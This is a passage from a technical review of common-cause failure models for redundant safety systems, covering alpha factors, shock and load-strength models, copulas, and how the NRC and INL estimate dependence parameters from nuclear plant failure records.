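where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k channels that include a given one. For all three channels in a group of three, that number is 1, so Q₃ is simply α₃Q. If Q is 0.001 and α₃ is 0.0047, a value in line with US reactor data, then all three channels fail together with probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. This is 4,700 times the one in a billion that the product rule gives.

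In non-staggered testing, the crew tests all the channels in one session, and the formula becomes

Qₖ = kαₖQ / (α_t C(m − 1, k − 1)), where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + … + mαₘ

The quantity α_t is the average number of channels that fail in one event. If α₂ is 0.02, for illustration, then α₁ is 0.9753 and α_t is about 1.03. Q₃ is then 3 × 0.0047 × 0.001 / 1.03, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly three times the figure for staggered testing.

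The difference comes from how long a failure stays hidden. Suppose a crew tests each of three standby pumps every 30 days. If it tests them all on the same day, a failure of all three can stay hidden for up to 30 days. If it tests one pump every 10 days, the next test of any pump reveals the failure, so a triple failure lasts a third as long on average. The failure of a single pump can stay hidden for up to 30 days on either schedule. The factor k in the second formula accounts for this. Dividing by α_t keeps the total at Q, since a triple failure counts as three failed channels.

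The benefit of staggered testing depends on what the crew does after finding the first fault. A crew that repairs the broken pump but waits 10 days to check the next one loses much of that benefit, and the formula for staggered testing then underestimates the risk.

### Shocks that may spare some channels

The binomial failure rate model starts from the causes. Events called shocks strike the whole group from time to time, and channels also fail separately between shocks. In a non-lethal shock, such as a spell of high humidity, each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others. A lethal shock disables every channel. If non-lethal shocks occur on a fraction μ of demands and lethal ones on a fraction ω, the probability that shocks disable all n channels is

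μpⁿ + ω

Samanta and Mitra trace an early version to W. E. Vesely, who used it to estimate the chance that several control rods in a boiling-water reactor fail together.

The model needs only three figures for shared failures, however large the group. It can therefore predict how a group of ten would behave from records of groups of three, which the alpha-factor model can't do without extra assumptions. But the prediction depends on how many of the recorded failures came from lethal shocks, and the counts alone don't show this because a non-lethal shock can also disable all three pumps. The table gives two interpretations of the pump records, which include 9 double and 3 triple failures.

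| Per 100,000 demands | All shocks non-lethal | Two lethal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-lethal shock disables a given pump, p | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Non-lethal shocks | 24 | 64 |
| Of these, shocks that disable no pump | 3 | 27 |
| Shocks that disable one pump | 9 | 27 |
| Shocks that disable two pumps | 9 | 9 |
| Shocks that disable all three pumps | 3 | 1 |
| Predicted joint failures of four pumps | 1.5 | 2.25 |
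| Predicted joint failures of ten pumps | 0.02 | 2.0 |

Both readings match the double and triple failures exactly, but their predictions for ten pumps differ by a factor of about 85. If every shock is non-lethal, each extra pump halves the probability that shocks cause all the pumps to fail. If two of the shocks were lethal, that probability can't fall below 2 in 100,000, however many pumps are added. To choose between the readings, an analyst has to find out what caused each of the three triple failures and whether that cause could have left a pump working.

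Many shocks go unrecognized, because one that disables no pump isn't recorded and one that disables a single pump looks like an independent failure. Rausand notes that some analysts count both as common-cause events, which is controversial but useful in some models. The model also assumes that p is the same in every non-lethal shock. Real shocks vary in severity, and models that allow for this need more than three parameters.

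The models ask for different data, shown here for a group of three channels.

| Model | Figures for shared failures | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | None | Failures of each channel |
| Beta factor | β | Channel failures, sorted into separate and shared |
| Basic parameter | Q₂, Q₃ | Events by number of channels failed, and the number of demands |
| Multiple Greek letter | β, γ | Channel failures by number of other channels failed |
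| Alpha factor | α₂, α₃ | Events by number of channels failed, and the pattern of testing |
| Binomial failure rate | μ, p, ω | Events by number of channels failed, the number of demands, and the cause of each multiple failure |

The first, second, fourth and fifth models also need a value of Q.

### Common-cause events in a fault tree

A fault tree includes a known shared cause as a separate basic failure, like the electricity supply in the earlier example of two pumps. Rausand shows a small tree for two pressure sensors that can fail together if solids plug their shared pipe connection or a technician miscalibrates both.

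The residual term for unidentified causes enters in the same way. For three channels A, B and C, the analyst replaces the single basic failure under channel A with four:

A fails = A alone, or AB, or AC, or ABC

Here AB means a shared cause that disables exactly A and B. The same event AB also appears under channel B. If the system needs only one channel, multiplying out gives four kinds of cut set: ABC by itself, the three separate failures together, a separate failure with a shared failure of the other two (such as A's separate failure with BC), and two shared failures of overlapping pairs (such as AB with AC).

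With the alpha factors above and staggered testing, Q₁ is 9.75 × 10⁻⁴, Q₂ is 10⁻⁵ and Q₃ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. ABC accounts for more than 99 per cent of the joint failure probability, and the other cut sets together add about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the system needs two of its three channels, the three shared pairs also become cut sets and together contribute 3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ under the product rule, and most of it comes from the double failures that the beta-factor model leaves out.

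The new events also help in large trees, where the cutoff removed the earlier cut set of five channels. A common-cause event for all five is a cut set with a single member and will usually be far above the cutoff.

A model of m channels needs 2ᵐ − 1 basic failures, one for each combination of channels that could fail. That is 7 for three channels and 255 for eight. Nobody has records for 255 combinations, so analysts assume symmetry, meaning that the probability of a shared failure depends only on how many channels it involves. This is reasonable for identical pumps in a row, but it would have been a poor description of the generators at Fukushima, where the ones in basements were far more likely to flood together than with the one on higher ground.

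Human error can also break the symmetry. Samanta and Mitra consider an operator who works through three components in order and tends to repeat a mistake. A mistake that starts at the first component can affect all three. If the operator gets the first one right and makes the mistake at the second, it can affect only the last two. The second and third components can therefore fail as a pair, but the first and second can't. A mechanical failure that damages neighbouring components, by contrast, can start anywhere in the group. Samanta and Mitra argue that existing models were wrong to use the same formula for both kinds of failure. For a system that needs any two of three identical channels, the distinction matters little as long as the total probability of double failures is right. It matters more if the first channel in the procedure also carries the most load.

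### After one channel has failed

All these probabilities describe a group before anyone knows its condition. Once a crew finds one channel broken, the others are much more likely to be broken too. For a group of three in which channel A has failed, Rausand gives the probability that all three have failed as Q₃/Q, and the probability that exactly one other channel has failed as 2Q₂/Q.

With staggered testing and the same alpha factors, these are 0.0047 and 0.02. Finding A broken therefore raises the probability that no channel works from about 1 in 210,000 to about 1 in 210. Under the product rule, that probability would rise from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, so an engineer who trusted the rule would see little reason to check the other two channels quickly.

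Unlike an unexplained failure, taking A out of service for planned maintenance provides no evidence about B and C. The probability that both fail on demand is then Q₂ + Q₃, plus about 10⁻⁶ for independent failures that happen to coincide, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ in total. This is about 300 times lower than after an unexplained failure, although A is unavailable in both cases. An analyst who models a breakdown as planned maintenance will therefore underestimate the probability by that factor.

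Knowing why A failed can raise or lower the estimate. If an investigation shows that the cause couldn't have affected B or C, the risk falls to roughly the level for planned maintenance. If A failed because of a faulty procedure that the crew used on all three, 0.0047 is too low. On Flight 855, the loss of oil from engine 2 was evidence about the other two engines, because the same pair of mechanics had worked on all three that night.

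After a failure, analysts enter it into the plant's risk model to estimate how serious it was. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010) propose a model for these assessments in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, concentrating on failures that accompany a wider deficiency, such as poor maintenance practice. The causal alpha factor method, which Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) assess in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, makes the alpha factors depend on the cause of failure. Dividing the records by cause leaves fewer events for estimating each factor, and triple failures are already scarce.

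A shared cause can make channels fail at different times. In Rausand's example, a room becomes more humid, which makes each of its gas detectors more likely to fail, but the failures may come a long time apart. If the crew investigates the first failure instead of only replacing the detector, they may find the humidity problem before the other detectors fail.

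## Where the dependence figures come from

The alpha factors in the NRC's own risk models come from the operating records of US nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) keeps a database of common-cause failures for the NRC and re-estimates the factors every few years. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) covers the years 2006 to 2020.

### From event reports to counts

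INL's analysts search the plants' failure reports for events that meet four criteria:

1. Two or more components in the same system at one plant failed or deteriorated.
2. They did so close enough together to put the system's job in doubt.
3. The failures had a single shared cause, and something the components had in common exposed the rest of the group to it too.
4. The cause was not a failure of equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

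The fourth criterion keeps out events such as the loss of a shared electricity supply, which the fault tree should already contain.

Many events are ambiguous. A crew may, for example, find one pump broken and two others worn but still running. Analysts therefore describe each event with an impact vector, which lists the probabilities that one component failed, that two failed, and so on. For a group of three, [0, 0, 1] means that all three failed and [0, 1, 0] that exactly two did. Ma and Kvarfordt also give the example [0.81, 0.18, 0.01] for a group with degraded components. These figures would result if one pump had failed and the analyst gave each of the other two a 0.1 chance of failing when needed. Both would work with probability 0.9² = 0.81, one would fail with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and both would fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The event therefore adds only 0.01 of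 a triple failure to the totals. Analysts also adjust the vector if the failures were far apart in time or may not have had the same cause.

Plants have different numbers of channels, so analysts have to convert events from one group size to another. Converting to a smaller group only requires counting. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists an event in which two of a plant's four diesel generators failed. If the plant had owned only two of those four, both would have failed with probability 1/6 and exactly one with probability 2/3.

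Applying data from a pair of generators to a larger group requires an assumption, because the records don't show whether a third generator would have failed too. Analysts use a mapping factor, ρ, for the chance that the cause would have disabled each extra component. In its 2003 update, INL lowered the recommended value from 0.85 to 0.50 after finding the old value very conservative. If a cause disabled both components of a pair, the chance that it would have disabled every component in a group of eight is ρ⁶. That chance is 0.38 with the old value and 0.016 with the new one, which is about 24 times lower.

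The mapping factor doesn't apply to lethal shocks, but analysts put only three of the events from 1997 to 2015 in this class.

### The prior and the update

Few component types have enough shared failures to support their own estimate. INL therefore starts with a prior distribution, a range of plausible values based on all types together, and updates it with each type's record. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, built the current prior from 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures between 1997 and 2015. Converted to groups of two, the data give 62.3 double failures among 3,042 failure events, so α₂ is 0.0205. For groups of three, they give 21.0 triple failures among 4,492 events, so α₃ is 0.0047.

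The prior for pairs is a beta distribution (the name has nothing to do with the beta factor) with parameters 0.469 and 22.4. In the update it counts as 0.469 double failures among about 22.9 failure events. This is a small weight for a summary of thousands of failures, because the method deliberately uses a broad distribution around the average. The updated mean is

α₂ = (0.469 + double failures) / (22.9 + all failure events)

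For emergency diesel generators that fail to start, Degonish uses one common-cause event, which disabled both generators of a pair, and 145.4 independent failures. The formula gives 1.469 / 169.3, or 0.0087. Without the common-cause event, it would give 0.0028. If the analyst had judged the second generator to be degraded, with a 0.1 chance of failing, the result would be 0.0034, so this one judgement can change the published value by a factor of 2.6.

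To guard against careless coding, INL has every event reviewed by two analysts, then by a risk analyst and outside experts. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder nevertheless say that identifying and describing the events still depends on engineering judgement.

The database also leaves out how the crew tested the components. Degonish points out that US plants stagger the tests of their diesel generators and must check the others after one fails, but that it is harder to establish how other equipment is tested. If a generator fails to start on 0.00222 of demands and α₂ is 0.0087, the earlier formulas give a joint failure probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ with staggered testing and 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ without it.

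### Fewer events and lower priors

Common-cause events have become much rarer in US plants. Ma and Kvarfordt give these counts, where a "complete" event is one that disabled the whole group at once. The counts include errors in set points, such as the pressure at which a valve opens, but INL leaves those errors out when it estimates alpha factors.

| Period | All events | Per year | Complete events | Per year |
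|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

An alpha factor is a fraction of failures, so it falls only if shared failures decline faster than separate ones. Ma and Kvarfordt report that, in a group of two components, the prior for both failing fell by half, from 0.041 (1991–2005 data) to 0.0205 (1997–2015 data). The prior for all three failing in a group of three fell from 0.0087 to 0.0047. The full series of priors is less steady than this comparison of two periods.

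| Version of the prior | Years of data | Both of two | All three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1980–1995 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 2003 | 1985–2003 | 0.031 | 0.0072 |
| 2005 | 1991–2005 | 0.041 | 0.0087 |
| 2007 | 1991–2007 | 0.026 | 0.0058 |
| 2010 | 1995–2005 | 0.017 | 0.0059 |
| 2021 | 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 0.0047 |

The 2005 and 2010 versions share eleven years of data, but their values for pairs differ by more than a factor of two. INL did not publish how it calculated the earlier priors, so it is hard to separate changes in the plants from changes in method. The comparison with 2005 also makes the latest drop look larger. Compared with the 2007 prior, the value for pairs fell by only a fifth. INL had published the 2007 prior, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found that its software was still using the 2005 one.

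The estimates for particular components vary much more than the priors. The highest α₂ is 0.153, for extreme environmental conditions plugging the moving screens that filter cooling water at the intake. The value is 0.085 for service-water strainers plugged by environmental causes and 0.011 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. In *Modeling Common Cause Failures*, a presentation for EPRI, Wishart (2026) argues that analysts should model extreme environmental events separately as hazards, as they do with floods. An average across many plants is a poor guide to whether debris will plug the intake at one site.

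The estimate for pumps is based on four common-cause events in 15 years, and its 90 per cent range runs from 0.0017 to 0.026. Other estimates are based on even less data. Only five US plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps in their auxiliary feedwater systems, which supply water to the steam generators when the main supply fails. Those plants recorded no failures to start, shared or separate, so the published α₂ is the prior, 0.0205. INL first published 0.0057 because it had included separate failures at plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible. Correcting the mistake raised the value by a factor of 3.6.

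As equipment improves, the fraction of failures that are shared becomes harder to estimate, because there are fewer failures to count. INL plans to use data from 2011 to 2025 in its next update, dropping five earlier years in which shared failures were more common. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the falling number of events one of the biggest challenges for future estimates and says that INL may need a new method.

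### Dividing the data by component or cause

One response is to use a prior better suited to the type of component. INL has developed separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that the priors for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent lower than the general prior, while the prior for strainers is two to three times higher. They recommend using the component-specific priors in the next update.

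They are more cautious about the causal alpha factors, which depend on why a component failed. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the general α₂ is 0.0107, compared with 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. Three of the five causes can have values above the general one because each value is a fraction of the failures from that cause alone. The causal factors call for caution because they mix different components and kinds of failure, and because INL's categories often don't match the shortcoming an inspector has found.

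The database also allows only one cause per event. Wishart notes that this is often the immediate cause, which may be a symptom of a deeper one. An analyst coding the loss of the generators at Fukushima would have to choose between extreme environmental stress, for the flood, and design error, for putting the equipment where water could reach it. These causes belong to different groups with different alpha factors. Wishart suggests allowing several causes with a weight for each, but dividing so few events more finely would give the priors even more influence.

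### Pooling records between countries

The other response is to collect more events. Nine countries, including the United States, share their records through the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which covers 202 reactor units, or about 48 per cent of the world's total. In *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (2026), Chatri, Azhar and colleagues count 2,197 events in about 209,000 group-years. A group-year is one group of similar components observed for a year, so a group has an event about once a century. Only 173 of the events were complete failures, or about one per 1,200 group-years.

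According to Chatri and colleagues, the most common cause of complete failures in the larger collection is human action in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects. Using different suppliers therefore looks less useful on its own, since parts from two factories can still share a maintenance procedure.

Pooling records from different countries can average together groups with different risks, because countries differ in their regulations, maintenance and rules about which minor faults to report. In two trial calculations, for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, the ICDE found that some of the data varied significantly between groups and that analysts had to discard records that didn't apply. The resulting estimates were still similar to other published values, which suggests that the general level of dependence for this equipment isn't peculiar to the American database.

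### Scoring a design without failure records

Many industries have no comparable database. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, offers them a checklist for estimating the beta factor (β). Engineers score a design's defences against shared failures, and the total determines β. Better defences give a lower value. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found that methods based on the standard use 13 factors. The factors across all the checklist methods they reviewed include the separation, similarity and complexity of components, as well as procedures and training.

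The standard uses a separate value, β_D, for failures that automatic diagnostics detect. The rate of dangerous common-cause failures is then

λ_CC = βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD

where λ_DU is the rate of dangerous failures that stay undetected and λ_DD the rate of those the diagnostics find. Suppose a channel has 2 undetected and 8 detected failures per million hours, with β at 5 per cent and β_D at 2 per cent. The shared rate is 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26 per million hours. Diagnostics can reduce the shared fraction if they reveal a fault in one channel before the same cause has disabled the next, but they can't do this when one event disables both at once.

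Engineers who use a checklist have to examine the coupling factors, and they get credit for reducing them. They can also use it before a system exists. But Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that methods of this kind depend heavily on expert judgement, and small differences in judgement can add up. In one older method, β is the product of partial factors for 19 defences. If one assessor gave every defence 0.9, β would be 0.135. If another gave every defence 0.8, β would be 0.014, about a tenth as large. Without failure records, nobody could tell which estimate was closer.

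### Borrowing the values for new technology

For components that don't fit any of INL's categories, Ma and Kvarfordt say that a general distribution, or the prior alone, may be appropriate. Analysts can reasonably defend borrowing such a figure, because leaving out the shared term amounts to setting it to zero. Take two channels with staggered testing that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶, while the general prior gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels turned out to be as dependent as the intake screens, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The prior would be too low by a factor of 7 and the product rule by a factor of about 150. If they were more like diesel generators that fail to take up their load, for which α₂ is 0.0032, the prior would be about five times too high. The product rule would be about four times too low, which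 would make the system look safer than it was.

This defence works best for equipment that resembles what is in the database. The values come from pumps, valves and generators in plants that test their safety equipment regularly and investigate its failures. They already include the benefit of that testing and investigation, so a new system without these practices could have a much higher shared fraction. The analyst needs to explain which coupling factors the two systems have in common and which are new, and give a range wide enough to cover the difference.

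Within the nuclear industry, the clearest difficulty is with digital control systems, for which the ICDE has only 10 common-cause events from 59 group-years of observation. Five of the 10 disabled every redundant component, compared with 48 of the 460 events for centrifugal pumps. Ten events are too few to establish a rate, and Chatri and colleagues intend to use them for qualitative lessons instead. But analysts have no basis in these events for assuming that copies of a digital controller fail together as rarely as pumps do.

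## Conditions that weaken every backup at once

Published alpha factors average over all the conditions in which US plants ran their equipment, but a system may face its harshest conditions when it needs its backups. On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing down the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 people on board when all four engines shut down. *Dependent and Common Cause Failures* (Signoret and Leroy, 2020) attributes the shutdown to a loss of lubricating oil pressure and adds that the rough conditions made the rescue difficult. Helicopters evacuated 470 passengers before the crew restarted three engines. Multiplying the chance of losing the engines by the chance of a failed rescue would have understated the danger, because both were more likely in a storm.

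### Independence within each condition

Channels can fail independently in any given weather and still tend to fail together over a year, because the weather varies. Engineers call failures conditionally independent when, in any one condition, the failure of one channel doesn't change the failure probability of the others.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that Hughes proposed for hardware in 1987. In this model, a component's failure probability depends on its environment, which Hughes defined broadly enough to include maintenance policy. Suppose one of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system fails to start. The environment is then probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. The first failure is evidence about the conditions both pumps face, but it doesn't cause the second.

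Let θ be the probability that a channel fails in whatever condition the system meets on a given demand. Its average over all demands, E[θ], is the ordinary failure probability per demand, p. Within one condition the failures are independent, so two identical channels both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the conditions gives E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − p²,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

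The product rule is correct only if θ, the probability that a channel fails in a given condition, is the same in every condition. If θ varies, the probability that two identical channels fail together exceeds the product rule's value by the variance of θ. In the worst case, each condition disables either every channel or none. Then θ is always 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ and the pair fails as often as a single channel. Littlewood expects real systems to fall between constant θ and this worst case. For n channels, the probability that all fail together is E[θⁿ], the average of θⁿ over conditions.

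### A severe condition on 1 demand in 100

Suppose 99 per cent of demands come in ordinary conditions, where each channel fails with probability 0.0001. The other 1 per cent come in severe conditions, where each fails with probability 0.1. Then:

p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

P(both fail) = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

P(all three fail) = 0.99 × 0.0001³ + 0.01 × 0.1³ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵

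The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for two channels and 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ for three. These are too low by factors of about 83 and 7,500, even though the correlation between two channels' failures is only 0.09. In a million demands, each channel fails about 1,100 times, and about 1,000 of those failures come in severe conditions. If one channel has failed, conditions are severe with probability 0.91, so the other fails with probability 0.091. Each channel after the second makes joint failure 10 times rarer, not about 900 times rarer as the product rule predicts.

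Signoret and Leroy observe that an event that multiplies failure rates by 100 is likely to look like a common cause, while one that doubles them will probably go unnoticed. In the table, the severity varies, while severe conditions always occur on 1 per cent of demands and the ordinary failure probability stays at 0.0001.

| Severe conditions multiply the failure probability by | Average failure probability, p | Two channels: true figure ÷ product rule | Three channels: true figure ÷ product rule |
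|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000101 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.000109 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.000199 | 26 | 1,270 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 83 | 7,500 |

Overlooking a condition that doubles every channel's failure probability does little harm. Overlooking a tenfold increase is more serious. It raises each channel's average failure probability by only 9 per cent, which would be hard to see in the records of a single channel, but it makes a triple failure more than eight times as likely as the product rule predicts.

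How much an improvement reduces joint failure depends on the conditions in which it helps. In the original example, making each channel ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions barely changes the joint failure probability. The same improvement in severe conditions reduces that probability by a factor of about 100. It also reduces the fraction of one channel's failures that the other shares from 9.1 to 0.5 per cent. An analyst who kept the old fraction as a fixed beta factor would overestimate the joint failure probability 18-fold. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether the shared fraction stays constant as components improve.

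### What pair records leave open

Different mechanisms can produce the same failure record for two channels. Suppose θ doesn't vary, each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 1,000, and a shock that always disables every channel occurs on about 1 demand in 10,000. The failure rates for one channel and for a pair then match those in the previous example, as does the correlation of 0.09.

| Channels, one needed | Severe conditions on 1 per cent of demands | Shock that disables every channel |
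|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The triple failure rate differs between the columns by a factor of ten. With ten channels, the rate at which all ten fail together differs by a factor of about a hundred million. Data on pairs alone cannot show which column is right, however much is collected.

Conditional independence narrows the range of possible triple failure probabilities. Without it, the pair correlations are consistent with a probability as low as zero. If the channels are identical and fail independently within each condition, the probability is at least P(both fail)²/p, which is 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ here. The upper limit is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, the value for the shock that disables everything. To narrow this elevenfold range further, an analyst needs records of triple failures or engineering knowledge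 of how bad the severe conditions can get.

### Channels with different weaknesses

Littlewood extends Hughes's model to channels of different types, whose failure probabilities θ_A and θ_B respond differently to the conditions. The result is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, so diverse channels could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose channel A fails with probability 0.1 in storms, channel B fails with probability 0.1 in heatwaves, and each channel otherwise fails with probability 0.0001. Storms and heatwaves each account for 1 per cent of demands and never coincide. Each channel is as unreliable on average as before, but both fail together with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of what the product rule gives. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller had similarly extended Eckhardt and Lee's model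 of separately written programs, which uses inputs of varying difficulty instead of environments.

Analysts often know how conditions affect one channel but not the other. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a pair in which one channel contains software and the other contains only hardware. The analyst may know only the software's average failure probability. The paper shows that this average, combined with the variation in the hardware's failure probability across conditions, is enough to calculate a useful upper limit on the probability that both channels fail together.

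The two-condition example shows how such a limit can work. Suppose the hardware fails with probability 0.1 in severe conditions, and the software fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall. In the worst case, all the software's failures happen in severe conditions. If the two channels fail independently within each condition, the probability that both fail is then 0.001 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴. This is a tenth of the limit of 0.001 that applies when nothing is known about dependence.

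### Shocks that arrive over time

Some systems have to run for days, so the timing of failures matters. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, model two components under three independent streams of shocks, each arriving at random at a constant average rate. Shocks in the first stream destroy component 1, at rate λ₁, and shocks in the second destroy component 2, at rate λ₂. Shocks in the third destroy both, at rate λ₁₂. If X and Y are the components' lifetimes, then

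P(X > s and Y > t) = exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

The last term contains the later of the two times because a shared shock before then would destroy a component that has to survive until then. Suppose each component's separate rate is 9.5 per million hours and the shared rate is 0.5 per million hours. Over 100 hours, the probability of failure is about 0.001 for each component and about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ for both together. This matches the earlier beta-factor result for β = 0.05, so for two similar components the model is a continuous-time version of the beta-factor model.

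With three components there are seven streams: one for each component, one for each pair and one for all three. The analyst can set the pair and triple rates separately, which avoids the beta factor's assumption that a shared cause disables every component. However, a system with n components requires 2ⁿ − 1 rates. Karlis (2003), in *ML Estimation for Multivariate Shock Models via an EM Algorithm*, writes that such models had seen little practical use, mainly because estimation is numerically difficult.

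Marshall and Olkin also allow shocks that don't always destroy what they hit, and the formula keeps the same form. For example, a shared shock might occur every 100,000 hours, destroying both components half the time and otherwise doing no damage. This gives the same joint failures as a shock that occurs every 200,000 hours and always destroys both, so failure records alone can't distinguish the two cases.

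The model suits sudden events, such as Marshall and Olkin's example of a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it. It doesn't suit lasting conditions. When one gas detector fails in a room that has become humid, there is reason to expect more failures. But in the model, if component 1 fails from its own stream, component 2 still faces the same rates as before, so the first failure doesn't make a second more likely. The model also can't represent the 1965 blackout, where each lost power line raised the load on the rest.

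### Loads and strengths

The common-load model treats conditions as a continuous scale. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, describes a version for large groups of components. Every demand places the same load on all the channels. Each channel has its own strength and fails if the load exceeds it. If f(x) is the probability density of a load x, and F(x) is the probability that a channel's strength is below x, then

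P(m particular channels all fail) = ∫ f(x) F(x)ᵐ dx

This is the average of θᵐ again, with F(x) as θ. A load that breaks one channel will often spare the next if strengths vary widely, but will probably break them all if strengths are nearly equal.

Earthquakes fit the model well because engineers can measure the load as ground acceleration. Engineers call F(x) a fragility curve. The example below uses three sizes of earthquake, with acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The pumps have a median strength of 0.9 g and a lognormal spread of 0.4.

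| Ground acceleration | Chance per year | Chance that a given pump fails | One pump fails, per year | Two pumps fail, per year | Three pumps fail, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.6 g | 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 g | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

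The rarest earthquake accounts for about a fifth of the risk to one pump, half the risk to a pair and three-quarters of the risk to all three. The more backups a system has, the more its safety depends on the least familiar conditions. Multiplying the yearly risks for two pumps would put the risk to the pair at 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 9,000 times too low.

These figures hold only if the pumps' strengths vary independently. If a contractor used the same undersized bolts on every pump, part of that variation is shared. Mankamo moves any shared part of the strength to the load side of the comparison, so a common weakness has the same effect as a heavier load. If the pumps always had equal strength, every earthquake that broke one would break them all, and the figure for two pumps would rise from 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

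Mankamo writes that most systems have too many possible failure mechanisms, each too rare, for analysts to measure a physical load. They instead choose load and strength curves that reproduce the recorded multiple failures. His version combines a base load, which accounts for most single and double failures, with an occasional extreme load, which represents environmental shocks, hidden design faults or systematic maintenance errors. It has four parameters regardless of the group's size, while the alpha-factor model needs another parameter for each added channel. The same four values also apply to any part of the group.

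Mankamo applies the model to ten pilot valves that helped relieve pressure at the Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors in Finland. A given valve fails with probability 0.04, both valves in a given pair fail with probability 0.0082, and all ten fail with probability 0.00106. The product rule gives about 10⁻¹⁴ for all ten. The chance that a given valve has failed is 20 per cent if another has failed and 94 per cent if all nine others have. The extreme load causes less than a tenth of single-valve failures but about 97 per cent of failures of all ten.

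Little evidence supports the last figure. The records cover 34 tests and demands on the group, and analysts counted only 0.05 of a ten-valve failure among them, a partial weight like those in INL's impact vectors. Another set of estimates in the same report gives a probability of 0.0004 for losing all ten. Mankamo acknowledges that sparse data limit every model of this type.

### Copulas and joint extremes

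Sometimes the channels face different but related loads. Two radio masts a few miles apart, for example, are exposed to similar but not identical winds. A copula is a formula that combines two probability distributions into a joint one, so an analyst can model the wind at each mast first and then choose how the two winds depend on each other.

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a pair of bell-curve variables with correlation r. Correlation is a natural measure of dependence for such variables. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces several common errors to the assumption that correlation works equally well for other distributions.

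Tail dependence is the probability that one load is beyond an extreme level given that the other is beyond an equally rare level, in the limit as that level becomes ever rarer. For a Gaussian copula, this limit is zero for any correlation below 1. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that zero tail dependence is not the same as independence in the tail. *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012), a study of financial contagion, therefore overstates the case when it concludes from the zero limit that sufficiently extreme events under this copula appear to occur independently.

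Suppose an analyst has enough wind records to study gusts that each of two masts meets on 1 day in 100. On 13 per cent of the days when one mast meets such a gust, the other does too, which fits a Gaussian copula with r = 0.5. For rarer gusts, the copula's figure falls, but the true figure could stay at 13 per cent if the strongest gusts come from storms that cover both masts.

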